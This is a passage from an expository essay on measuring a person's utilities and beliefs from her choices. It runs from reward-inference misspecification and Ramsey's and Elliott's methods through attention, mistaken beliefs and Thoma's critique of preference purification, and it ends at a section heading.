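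Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok this year and Cardiff next year. If she values next year's rewards at 90% of this year's, Cardiff is about 1.1 times as good as Bangkok. An observer who thinks she values them at 50% will conclude that Cardiff is twice as good. If the observer later learns her true discount rate but keeps the inferred utilities, they will recommend waiting for Cardiff, although she is indifferent.

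These results concern whether the inferred reward function is *exactly* right in the relevant respect, so they don't show that a small mistake in the model does much harm. An error of 0.02 in the utility of Bangkok, for example, will not matter for most purposes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment of the subject, gives the same exact conditions for the logit model.

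Every model of human behaviour is slightly wrong, so in practice it matters more whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in those rewards. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models of people guarantee better inferences.

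Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to some of those assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also measure error by the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by 100 can change them greatly by this measure, even though her preferences stay the same. If all her rewards are close to 0, reversing their signs changes them very little but reverses her preferences. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Using this distance, they conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

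The logit model illustrates this sensitivity. Suppose the traveller chooses Bangkok over Amsterdam 99% of the time and Cardiff over Amsterdam 99.9% of the time. The utility differences are then 4.6 and 6.9, which puts Bangkok two thirds of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she chose Cardiff 99.99% of the time instead, the second difference would be 9.2, and Bangkok would be only halfway. A change of less than one choice in a thousand has lowered her utility for Bangkok from 0.67 to 0.5. If she sometimes presses the wrong button, those mistakes could easily have a larger effect. At frequencies such as 73% and 88%, a change of 0.1 percentage points hardly affects the result.

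An observer can also be wrong about what the options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she could not properly assess a cheaper one. A robot that thinks she properly assessed both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, by her true rewards, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot becomes more confident that she wants the opposite of what she does want. Other mistakes about the options do much less damage, so an observer who is unsure what someone considered can choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

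## Axioms that apply to only some of a person's preferences

With an error model, we keep all of a person's choices and try to explain the bad ones. We could instead measure her utilities using only choices so simple that she probably gets them right. For example, she may be bad at comparing investment portfolios but consistent in her choices about coin tosses with a holiday as the prize. If her preferences about coin tosses obey suitable axioms, they might determine her utilities even if her other preferences violate those axioms.

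### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" contains the basic technique. He assumed that people maximise expected utility in general, but the technique needs only gambles with two prizes.

It starts with a proposition in which the person has a credence of one half. Ramsey required this proposition to be *ethically neutral*, which means that she doesn't care whether it is true, apart from what she wins or loses by it. Suppose it is that a coin will land heads. We offer the traveller these gambles:

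- Cardiff if the coin lands heads, Amsterdam if it lands tails
- Amsterdam if the coin lands heads, Cardiff if it lands tails

She prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, so she will take the first gamble if she thinks heads is more likely and the second if she thinks tails is more likely. If she is indifferent between the gambles, her credence in heads and in tails must each be one half. We learn this without asking her about probabilities or knowing how much she prefers Cardiff.

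Neutrality matters because the proposition could otherwise change the value of the prizes. Suppose we use rain in Cardiff instead of a coin, and her utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 1 for Cardiff in dry weather and 0.6 for Cardiff in the rain. She will be indifferent between the two gambles when her credence in rain is 0.625, because 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375 × 1, but we would wrongly record that credence as 0.5.

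The next step compares differences in utility, and it takes four outcomes. Suppose the traveller is also indifferent between these gambles:

- Cardiff if the coin lands heads, Amsterdam if it lands tails
- Bangkok if the coin lands heads, Dublin if it lands tails

MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, spell out the algebra. If she maximises expected utility, her indifference implies:

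½u(Cardiff) + ½u(Amsterdam) = ½u(Bangkok) + ½u(Dublin)

We can double both sides and rearrange:

u(Cardiff) − u(Bangkok) = u(Dublin) − u(Amsterdam)

If she switches from the first gamble to the second, she gets Bangkok instead of Cardiff on heads and Dublin instead of Amsterdam on tails. She is indifferent between the gambles, so the utility she would lose on heads must equal the utility she would gain on tails.

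With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, we can infer from this only that the utilities of Bangkok and Dublin add up to 1. Two more answers are enough to determine both. If she likes Edinburgh exactly as much as a coin toss for Cardiff or Amsterdam, Edinburgh's utility is 0.5. If she likes Dublin exactly as much as a coin toss for Edinburgh or Amsterdam, Dublin's utility is 0.25, so Bangkok's is 0.75.

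### A check on the coin

The tradeoff method also finds equal steps in utility, but it works whatever weight the person gives to heads. Ramsey's method requires a weight of exactly one half, and his test for a credence of one half does not guarantee that weight. Suppose she always gives the better prize in a coin toss a weight of 0.4 and the worse prize 0.6. Swapping Cardiff and Amsterdam between heads and tails makes no difference to her, so she passes the test. But her indifference in the four-city comparison would mean that the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is 1.5 times the step from Amsterdam to Dublin.

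One more question would reveal this. Suppose she finds Edinburgh as good as a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, Dublin as good as one between Edinburgh and Amsterdam, and Bangkok as good as one between Cardiff and Edinburgh. We then ask her to compare Edinburgh with a coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin. If she weights the prizes equally, she will be indifferent, since the toss is worth ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5.

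But if she gives the better prize a weight of 0.4, the cities that match these descriptions have utilities of 0.4 (Edinburgh), 0.16 (Dublin) and 0.64 (Bangkok). The toss between Bangkok and Dublin is worth 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352, so she prefers Edinburgh. The only weight between 0 and 1 that makes her indifferent is one half. We can therefore test this part of Ramsey's assumption without already knowing her utilities, at least if she gives the better prize the same weight in every coin toss.

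### Elliott's theorem

Ramsey did not work out his theory in full because, he said, this would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two" (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*). Elliott develops Ramsey's method into a complete theorem for people who are frequently irrational.

The theorem covers outcomes and gambles of the form "o₁ if P, o₂ otherwise". The person must believe that the first prize implies P and that the second implies P is false. If P is that it will rain in Cardiff, a suitable first prize is a *wet* trip to Cardiff. P therefore need not be ethically neutral, because the value of each prize already includes any effect of the weather. To test whether her credence in P is one half, we then substitute prizes of equal value, such as a trip in dry weather that she likes as much as the wet one.

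Elliott's main conditions on her preferences are:

- *Order.* She can compare any two of these outcomes and gambles, and her preferences among them are transitive.
- *Even chances.* If a gamble depends on a proposition with a credence of one half, she doesn't care which such proposition it is or which prize goes with which side.
- *Differences.* If Ramsey's method shows that one step in utility is at least as large as a second, and the second at least as large as a third, it must also show that the first is at least as large as the third.
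- *Best prize.* She never prefers a gamble to the better of its two prizes.
- *Steady odds.* The utility of a bet on P always lies the same fraction of the way from the worse prize to the better one, whatever the prizes are.
- *Equivalence.* If she believes that two propositions amount to the same thing, she treats them alike.

The remaining conditions mostly ensure that there are enough outcomes and gambles to make the measurements, and that no difference in utility is infinitely larger than another.

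Elliott first constructs the traveller's utilities from even-chance gambles and then uses them to find her credences. If she likes "Cardiff if P, Amsterdam otherwise" exactly as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok has utility 0.75, her credence in P is 0.75. The steady-odds condition ensures that a bet with different prizes gives the same credence.

If she satisfies all the conditions, she maximises expected utility over these outcomes and gambles relative to one set of credences, and her utilities are unique except for their zero and unit. As usual, this uniqueness is relative to the decision rule. *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* (Elliott, 2017) distinguishes partial models of a person's attitudes from complete ones. A partial model can describe her utilities for some outcomes without implying that she has none for the rest.

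### How much irrationality it permits

The theorem places almost no constraints on a person's credences except that her credences in P and in not-P must add up to 1, and that she must give the same credence to propositions she believes equivalent. In one of Elliott's examples, someone has a credence of 0.75 in P but only 0.25 in "P or Q", which is like thinking that rain is 75% likely but that rain or snow is only 25% likely. A person may also give some credence to impossible propositions, or less than full credence to necessary ones.

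She can also miss logical implications, because under the interpretation that Elliott prefers, the theorem depends on which implications she believes in. For example, "There are dogs" logically implies that there are infinitely many prime numbers, since every proposition implies every necessary truth, but hardly anyone would notice this.

Finally, the conditions don't apply to gambles with three or more prizes. The traveller could follow any rule for a raffle between three cities. She could also make the Allais choices, because the gamble L₁ can pay $0, $2,400 or $2,500.

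However, people can violate independence even when each gamble has only two prizes. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok for certain to an 80% chance of Cardiff, but prefers a 20% chance of Cardiff to a 25% chance of Bangkok, where the other prize in each gamble is Amsterdam. If her credences match the stated chances, no utilities fit both preferences, as in Bonanno's example of Susan.

Elliott's theorem may still apply to her, since her credences need not match the stated chances. If her credences are 0.7 for the 80% chance, 0.3 for the 20% chance and 0.35 for the 25% chance, a utility of 0.75 for Bangkok fits both preferences. If she knows the chances, these "credences" are really probability weights. But the theorem derives her utilities from even-chance gambles, so they can still be right as long as she weights even chances correctly.

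Elliott also shows what happens if we drop the conditions that seem least plausible. Without steady odds, we may only be able to place a person's credence in P within a range. For example, if the utility of one bet on P is halfway between the utilities of its prizes, and the utility of another is a quarter of the way from its worse prize to its better one, we can infer that her credence is between 0.25 and 0.5. Her utilities for the outcomes are still unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

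Dropping completeness is a greater loss, because an outcome may then have a set of utilities rather than a single one, as Bangkok did for the undecided traveller. The person's credences also become less definite, since Elliott calculates them from utilities.

### Whether people satisfy the conditions

Elliott calls this an empirical matter and does not claim to settle it. He thinks people probably come close if they have time to reflect and are not affected by anxiety, drugs or alcohol. Much of the evidence against expected utility theory involves more complicated options than his theorem covers. He adds that the leading psychological models still resemble the theory, since they usually multiply utilities by weights and add the results.

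The resemblance is weak evidence that the measured utilities are correct. Someone who gives an even chance of the better prize a weight of 0.25 also multiplies utilities by weights, but Ramsey's method would get her utilities wrong. Preferences among simple gambles can also be cyclic, as Tversky found with gambles that paid either one prize or nothing.

Daniel Ellsberg described another difficulty in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win a prize if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win the prize if the ball is *not* red than if it is *not* black. The first preference implies a higher credence in red than in black. If credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, the second implies the reverse. So Elliott's theorem doesn't apply to people with these preferences,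 even though every bet has only two outcomes.

Elliott acknowledges that the theorem may need fundamental revision if people with imprecise credences follow a rule very different from expected utility maximisation. He also reports several other limits:

- The condition on differences is hard to justify unless we already think that the person maximises expected utility over these gambles.
- The theorem assumes that she is neither averse to risk nor attracted to it. If she is, Elliott suggests considering the preferences she would have if she were neutral, but we can't observe those.
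- We need to know in advance which propositions she has credences in. Her preferences don't reveal this.
- The theorem applies to the options as she understands them. Since wording can affect this, an experimenter may misjudge which outcomes she is comparing.

The assumption about risk matters most for measuring utility. Asking her to compare Edinburgh with a coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin would help to test it, and a similar test with money would be easy to run.

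### Measuring beliefs without measuring utility

In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2023) uses the same strategy to measure a person's beliefs. The central axioms apply only to what Neth calls test acts, which yield a better prize if some event happens and a worse one otherwise. As in Savage's theory, we infer which of two events a person thinks is more likely from which one she would rather bet on.

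She must be able to compare any two test acts with the same prizes, and these comparisons must be transitive and must not depend on which prizes we use. She must like getting the better prize for certain at least as much as any bet on it, and any such bet at least as much as getting the worse prize for certain. Adding the same extra way of winning to two bets must not change her preference between them. For example, if she prefers betting on red to betting on black, she must also prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow".

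These axioms give only an order of likelihood. To get numbers, Neth borrows Savage's assumption that the person can divide the possibilities as finely as we like, for instance by considering long sequences of coin tosses. We can then divide them into ten events that she thinks equally likely, and find the largest number of these that together are no likelier than rain. If that number is three, her probability of rain is at least 0.3 and less than 0.4. As we repeat this with a hundred events, then a thousand, the proportion approaches her probability of rain. Neth proves that only one probability function fits all the person's comparisons.

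A person can satisfy these axioms while making the Allais choices. She can also violate stochastic dominance. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete, most people chose the second of these gambles, although the first has better chances:

| Gamble | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% chance of $12 | 5% chance of $14 | 90% chance of $96 |
| Second | 10% chance of $12 | 5% chance of $90 | 85% chance of $96 |

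The axioms allow a person to find most options incomparable, such as a career as a doctor and one as a rock star. But someone with Ellsberg's preferences violates them, because her preference between two bets reverses when both are changed to also pay if a yellow ball is drawn.

Neth's method still works under probability weighting because it uses only the order in which a person ranks the bets. Someone who gives an even chance a weight of 0.25 will still want the better prize to depend on the more likely event. But this order doesn't show how much better one prize is than the other. We could learn that the traveller thinks rain has a probability of 0.3 and that she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, and still not know how close Bangkok is to either in utility. Neth accepts that we need another way to measure utility.

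State-dependent utility also remains a problem, since someone may prefer to bet on rain only because prizes are worth more to her when it rains.

Neth requires people's judgements of likelihood to obey the laws of probability, but doesn't assume that people maximise expected utility over simple bets. Elliott assumes that they do, but doesn't require their judgements of likelihood to obey those laws. Neth objects that Elliott's credences therefore need not be probabilities. This is a serious limitation for measuring probabilities, but does little harm to measuring utilities.

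### Which preferences to trust

Suppose the traveller's answers about coin tosses give Bangkok a utility of 0.75, but her choices between more complicated gambles suggest 0.5. Why should we trust her answers about coin tosses over her other choices?

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, raises two doubts about this kind of approach. It is far from obvious that we can divide an irrational person's preferences so that one part is enough to define her probabilities and utilities. Even if we can, it isn't clear why that part should set the standard for the rest and not the other way round. Easwaran instead starts with probabilities and utilities and uses them to work out what a person should prefer. This avoids having to choose a part, but it doesn't tell us how to find out what someone's utilities are.

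We don't have to assume in advance that part of every person's preferences satisfies the axioms, because we can ask each person the relevant questions and check whether their answers are consistent. If they aren't, we should conclude that the method doesn't work for that person.

However, consistency within a part of someone's preferences means little if we picked that part because it was consistent. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Any two of these preferences fit a utility function, but the first two make Cardiff best, the last two make Amsterdam best, and the first and last make Bangkok best. Likewise, someone who makes the Allais choices is consistent if we look at only one of the two. We therefore need to choose the part for some other reason, before we see the person's answers, and it has to contain enough questions that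 the answers could be inconsistent.

Simplicity is the obvious reason. There are fewer ways to misunderstand a coin toss between two cities than a gamble with six prizes and awkward probabilities. Neth gives an example in which a simple choice can guide a harder one. Ann would rather win $1 if a marble drawn from an urn is red than if it is black. She then has to choose between these options:

- $1 if the marble is red, $2 if it is yellow
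- $1 if the marble is black, $2 if it is yellow

If Ann thinks red is more likely than black, she should choose the first bet. If she chooses the second, she may have made a mistake there, or she may think black is more likely and have made her mistake in the simple bet. There is good reason to trust the simple bet more, because the other choice involves the same comparison between red and black, plus a yellow prize that could distract her.

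The argument is weaker when the two choices involve different considerations. People may answer questions about coin tosses carelessly but think for months about a career, and some may treat a coin toss as a game even though they hate uncertainty elsewhere in their lives. In such cases, their complicated choices may be better evidence of what they want. Relying on simple choices also doesn't remove a bias that affects all gambles, such as giving the better prize in every coin toss a weight of 0.4.

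In an experiment, a researcher could measure people's utilities for money with coin tosses, check them with the quarter-point question about Bangkok and Dublin, and compare them with the results of the tradeoff method. If the methods disagreed, the simplicity of the coin tosses would not be a good enough reason to rely on them.

If they agreed, the researcher could use the utilities to predict choices between gambles with three or more prizes, after estimating each person's probability weights from a separate set of those gambles. The researcher should also make the same predictions with utilities from an equally large, randomly chosen set of the person's other choices. If the coin-toss utilities predicted better, this would be good evidence that they influence choices in general and that simple gambles are a good place to measure them. But if each set of utilities predicted only the kind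 of choices it came from, the coin tosses would probably have revealed how the person treats coin tosses rather than a single utility function behind all her choices.

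## Separating mistakes from what a person prefers

A person with consistent preferences may still make inconsistent choices by mistake, perhaps because she overlooked an option or misjudged a probability. If we knew what went wrong, we could correct for it and recover her preferences. But we usually have to infer the mistake from the same choices it distorted.

### Options she did not notice

Suppose a traveller picks Cardiff from a brochure offering Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, then switches to Amsterdam when Bangkok sells out. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows that someone with a fixed ranking of the cities could choose like this if she doesn't notice every option, even though it looks irrational to switch when a city she hadn't picked sells out.

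In their model, a person picks the best option among those she notices. The assumption that does the work is that removing an option she had *not* noticed doesn't change which of the others she notices. It lets us interpret the traveller's switch:

1. If she had not noticed Bangkok, removing it would have made no difference, and she would have picked Cardiff again.
2. She switched, so she must have noticed Bangkok.
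3. She picked Cardiff although she had noticed Bangkok, so she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok.

Suppose she also picks Cardiff when the choice is between Cardiff and Bangkok, and Bangkok when it is between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Her choices between pairs now go in a circle, so no utility function fits them if she always notices both cities. If she doesn't, three rankings fit:

| Ranking, best first | What she overlooks |
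|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok | Amsterdam, whenever Bangkok is also on offer |
| Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok | Cardiff, when only Amsterdam is also on offer; Amsterdam, when only Bangkok is |
| Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam | Cardiff, when only Amsterdam is also on offer |

All three put Cardiff above Bangkok, but Amsterdam could rank anywhere. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that in their model we can infer only the preferences that such switches reveal and those that follow from them by transitivity.

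The assumption about attention is plausible for someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers, or only the first page of search results. It also holds for someone who is unaware of an option and doesn't know that she is missing anything. But it can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing one unnoticed product may help a shopper notice another. If Amsterdam stood out in the brochure only after Bangkok was removed, the traveller might have switched without ever noticing Bangkok. In that case, her switch would not be evidence that she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok.

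Choices can refute the model, for example if one switch in a person's choices implies that she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and another implies the reverse. But we need some assumption about attention to infer her preferences from her choices. Otherwise, she might have noticed only the option she picked each time, and any choices would fit any ranking.

The method also reveals nothing about the preferences of a consistent person, whose choices never change when an unchosen option disappears. The standard approach infers a full ranking from such choices only because it assumes that she notices every option. Eye-tracking could provide some of the missing information about what she notices. We could also assume that she always notices at least two options, so that every choice from a pair reveals a preference, but the traveller's circular choices would contradict that assumption. Even with a complete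 ranking, we would not know the distances between her utilities.

### Bad bets from a false belief

Mistaken beliefs can reveal more than unnoticed options do. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman who can bet on the toss of a fair coin in either of two ways:

- $120 if it lands heads, $90 if it lands tails
- $85 if it lands heads, $120 if it lands tails

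She prefers the first bet if she has seen no tosses, but the second if she has just seen three heads in a row. After three tails, she similarly accepts lower stakes to bet on heads.

Suppose the first bet pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and the second pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. If a person knows the coin is fair and likes money, no utility function explains why she would ever take the second bet, because both bets offer an even chance of $120 and $90 is better than $85. But suppose we assume only that money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. By taking the second bet, she loses the difference between $120 and $85 on heads and gains the smaller difference between $120 and $90 on tails, so she would take it only if she thought tails was more likely. She seems to commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

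Knowing this helps us interpret her other choices. After three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five *oranges* on heads and five *apples* on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit either way, which would be senseless if she thought the coin was fair. But she thinks tails is more likely, so she accepts less fruit for what seems to her a better chance of oranges. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she likes oranges more than apples and would choose them if no coin were involved.

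How much more she must like oranges depends on how wrong she is about the coin. Suppose her utility from apples is proportional to how many she gets, and likewise for oranges. If she thinks tails has a 60% chance, an orange must be worth more than 3.5 apples to her. If she thinks it has a 70% chance, an orange only has to be worth more than about 1.8 apples. So we can't measure the strength of her preference without measuring her belief.

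Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, adapt a standard procedure for inferring a person's beliefs from her choices. She chooses between two bets on a coin toss. One gives her a probability 1 − r of winning $1 if the coin lands tails, and the other gives her a probability r of winning $1 if it lands heads. Before the experimenter draws r from between 0 and 1, she states the value of r at which she would switch from tails to heads. If she believes tails has probability p, her chance of winning is p(1 − r) with the first bet and (1 − p)r with the second. These are equal when r = p, so her answer reveals p. The prize is always $1, so the shape of her utility function doesn't matter.

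They then compare two people, Giles and Fiona, who both maximise the expected square root of the money they win. Giles always gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5, but Fiona gives tails 0.55 after six heads. Here is how they would evaluate two bets after such a run:

| Bet | Giles | Fiona |
|---|---|---|
| $16 on heads, $10 on tails | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3.16 = 3.58 | 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 3.16 = 3.54 |
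| $9 on heads, $16 on tails | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.50 | 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 = 3.55 |

Fiona takes the second bet, although the first is better with a fair coin. But once we know her belief about the coin, we can determine her utility function as precisely as Giles's.

This still depends on money being worth the same to her on heads and on tails. Her choices would also fit someone who knows the coin is fair but especially enjoys winning on tails after a run of heads, much as the person betting on the weather might value prizes more in rain. Kőszegi and Rabin consider this taste wacky and point out that it would not help us interpret her choices between fruits. The gambler's fallacy is plausible, widely applicable and explains both kinds of choice, which is good reason to believe she commits it, even though her choices do not rule out every alternative.

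They add that ordinary revealed preference theory also relies on untestable assumptions. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might, in principle, be happiest if death were imposed on her without a choice. We reject this possibility because it is absurd, but no choice she makes could refute it, since it concerns a situation in which she does not choose.

### When two mistakes explain the same change of mind

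Common sense is less helpful when several mistakes are plausible. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who, before labour, predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic and would choose to do so. During labour, she asks for it.

Perhaps she had projection bias, meaning she underestimated how much her wants would change with her circumstances. In that case, her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or perhaps she had a self-control problem and gave in to immediate pain, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Both explanations fit the same change of mind, but they imply opposite conclusions about what she really prefers.

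More evidence could help us decide between such theories. Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a set time in the future. Those who answered while satiated offered significantly less than those who answered while deprived. The future situation was the same for both groups, so their current state should not have mattered. Projection bias predicts this difference, although we cannot infer from it what went wrong in the labour ward.

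If we know that someone has projection bias, we may be able to compare her utilities in different states. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people understand what they want while they are in the relevant state, and that some good, such as retirement savings, has the same value in every state. Suppose someone would give up $9 of savings to have a main course instead of a starter when she is hungry, but only $3 when she is not. For amounts this small, we can infer that having the main course instead is worth about three times as much to her when she is hungry. But in the case of the woman in labour, the first assumption is itself in dispute, since the self-control theory denies that she chooses best in the moment.

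### Counting only the choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to rank options without diagnosing mistakes. They rank option x above option y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and under every *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may influence her choice but that we don't count as part of the options. Examples include the time of the choice, the default option and the presentation of the alternatives.

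Suppose the traveller sees one of two brochures, one that emphasises prices or one full of photographs. Whichever she sees, her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. But with the first brochure, she likes Bangkok as much as a gamble that gives her a 60% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. With the second, she likes Bangkok as much as the same gamble with an 80% chance of Cardiff.

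| Chance of Cardiff in the gamble | Choice with prices | Choice with photographs | Bernheim and Rangel's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Bangkok | Bangkok | Bangkok above the gamble |
| 70% | Gamble | Bangkok | Neither above the other |
| 90% | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble above Bangkok |

If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, we can infer only that Bangkok's utility is from 0.6 to 0.8. This range gives us a set of utility functions, as with the undecided traveller, although this traveller has a definite preference each time. We could get a unique function only if she were indifferent at the same chance in every brochure. A third brochure could widen the range but not narrow it, and if it made her prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, we could no longer tell which of the two has the higher utility.

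The relation may not be transitive either. In the example of the sold-out holiday, the traveller never picks Bangkok when Cardiff is available, and never picks Amsterdam when Bangkok is available, so Cardiff ranks above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. But she picks Cardiff from all three cities and Amsterdam from just Amsterdam and Cardiff, so neither of those two ranks above the other. No utility function can match this ranking exactly, because it would have to put Cardiff above Amsterdam.

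Bernheim and Rangel show that the relation never forms a cycle. In a cycle, every option would rank below another in the group, so a person offered the whole group could not choose any of them. They also show that any criterion that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice.

However, respecting every choice can go against what someone wants. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example of a shopper who visits only a supermarket's first aisle, which has room for two products. Suppose the products are breakfast cereals, and she likes granola best, followed by muesli, porridge and cornflakes, in that order. The shop always puts cornflakes and porridge in the first aisle if it has them. Muesli and cornflakes come in big boxes that don't fit in the same aisle together, and granola goes in the first aisle only if there is space left.

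| In stock | In the first aisle | What she buys |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Cornflakes, porridge | Porridge |
| Muesli, porridge, granola | Muesli, porridge | Muesli |
| Muesli, granola | Muesli, granola | Granola |
| Muesli, cornflakes | Cornflakes | Cornflakes |

She never buys muesli when the shop has cornflakes, because the muesli is then in the second aisle, but she sometimes buys cornflakes when both are in stock. Bernheim and Rangel's relation therefore ranks cornflakes above muesli, although she prefers muesli. The limited-attention model ranks them correctly. When the cornflakes sell out, she switches from porridge to muesli, so she prefers porridge to cornflakes. When the porridge sells out too, she switches from muesli to granola, so she prefers muesli to porridge, and therefore to cornflakes.

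Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they define a person's options by the information available to her and let us exclude choices that are a poor guide to her welfare. If we knew that she visits only the first aisle, we could count only the cereals there as her options, but we would again be judging that she made a mistake.

They admit that some exclusions are necessary, since people's choices across all conceivable situations may conflict so much that they offer almost no guidance. They add that when someone chooses differently in advance and in the moment, as the pregnant woman did, choices alone can't settle which occasion to exclude. If we keep both occasions, neither option ranks above the other.

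### A rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists try to work out the consistent preferences a person would have if she reasoned without mistakes, and use these to measure her welfare. Critics call this *preference purification*. Using prospect theory to correct utilities is a sophisticated example. A simpler one is to assume that people really prefer the healthier of two snacks.

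Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach implicitly models a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. They consider this model psychologically and philosophically problematic.

The objection is convincing for some choices. If the traveller likes Bangkok more after seeing photographs and less after seeing prices, she may not have a hidden preference that one of the brochures obscures. The objection seems less convincing for Fiona, because we can explain her bad bets with a square-root utility function and a false belief, without supposing that part of her knows the coin is fair.

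Defenders of purification can also keep the method without assuming an inner rational agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes procedural from structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without such an agent. Purified preferences would then be a standard for a person's attitudes rather than a description of something already in her head.

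The philosopher Daniel Hausman also replied to Infante and colleagues, who acknowledged in their answer, *On the Econ within* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticised.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) accepts that the most plausible version of purification concerns the preferences a person *should* have. These preferences would still be hers in some sense if they followed from her underlying desires and commitments. But this version has to assume that only one set of consistent preferences follows from those desires and commitments.

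### Which precise preferences someone should have

Thoma asks us to imagine choosing between these flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who always chooses the flat that is better in two of the three respects prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. To become consistent, she has to change at least one of these preferences. If she changes the first, C is best. If she changes the second, D is best, and if she changes the third, E is. The argument is that nothing may determine which of them she should change:

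1. Rationality requires people to obey expected utility theory, and to have preferences that don't shift with irrelevant features of the context.
2. Some people violate these requirements because their desires are vague, or don't determine how to weigh one consideration against another.
3. Such a person could become consistent in several ways, and neither the theory nor her desires favour one of them.
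4. The welfare that these economists want to measure depends only on what the person herself wants.
5. Therefore, until she has settled on one set of consistent preferences, no single set measures her welfare.

The fact that a person should have precise preferences does not imply that there are particular precise preferences she should have. Similarly, a diner may be required to order one main course even though there may be no particular main course she should order.

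Thoma grants the first premise and thinks the best argument for it is that inconsistent people can be led into sure losses. She defends the second premise with three kinds of examples.

Some desires are vague. Suppose a row of flats runs from very tacky to tasteful, and each differs from the next by something as small as an ornate door handle. Someone who cares only whether a flat is tasteful may be indifferent between any two neighbouring flats, yet clearly prefer the last to the first. This violates transitivity, which would require her to strictly prefer some flat to its neighbour, but her desire for a tasteful flat doesn't determine which one.

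Other desires are precise on their own but don't determine a trade-off. A person may want more space and a shorter commute without an exact view of how many square metres are worth ten minutes on the train. Thoma imagines that D's building contains flats of every size, the largest of which is clearly better than C. Expected utility theory requires a precise size at which these flats become better than C, but the person's attitudes may not determine one.

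The third kind of example concerns risk, and matters most for measuring utility. Someone who makes the Allais choices can become consistent by changing either one. In Thoma's version, she first takes a certain €250 million over a gamble in which 89 tickets out of 100 also pay €250 million, 10 pay €1.25 billion and one pays nothing. She then takes a 10% chance of €1.25 billion over an 11% chance of €250 million. If nothing has a utility of 0 and €250 million has a utility of 1, the two repairs have these implications:

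| What she changes | Utility of €1.25 billion |
|---|---|
| The first choice, so that she takes the gamble | More than 1.1 |
| The second choice, so that she takes the 11% chance | Less than 1.1 |

Her desire for money alone doesn't determine which is correct, according to Thoma. If it did, someone who values every euro equally would have to assign €1.25 billion a utility of 5 and take the gamble in the first choice. But the axioms also allow such a person, if she dislikes risk, to take the certain €250 million and the 11% chance. The utility function that fits her choices then combines her desire for money with her attitude to risk. If she has no settled attitude to risk, even a perfectly precise desire for money doesn't determine her utilities.

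Correcting utilities with prospect theory can treat a preference as a mistake. Suppose the traveller finds Bangkok middling but hates suspense, so she is indifferent between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff. If we treat her dislike of suspense as a bias, we will lower Bangkok's utility from 0.75 to 0.5 and advise her to accept a 60% chance of Cardiff over Bangkok. Thoma objects that such corrections impose risk neutrality on people. If the traveller cares about avoiding suspense, the correction overrules one of her wants.

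### How far the argument reaches

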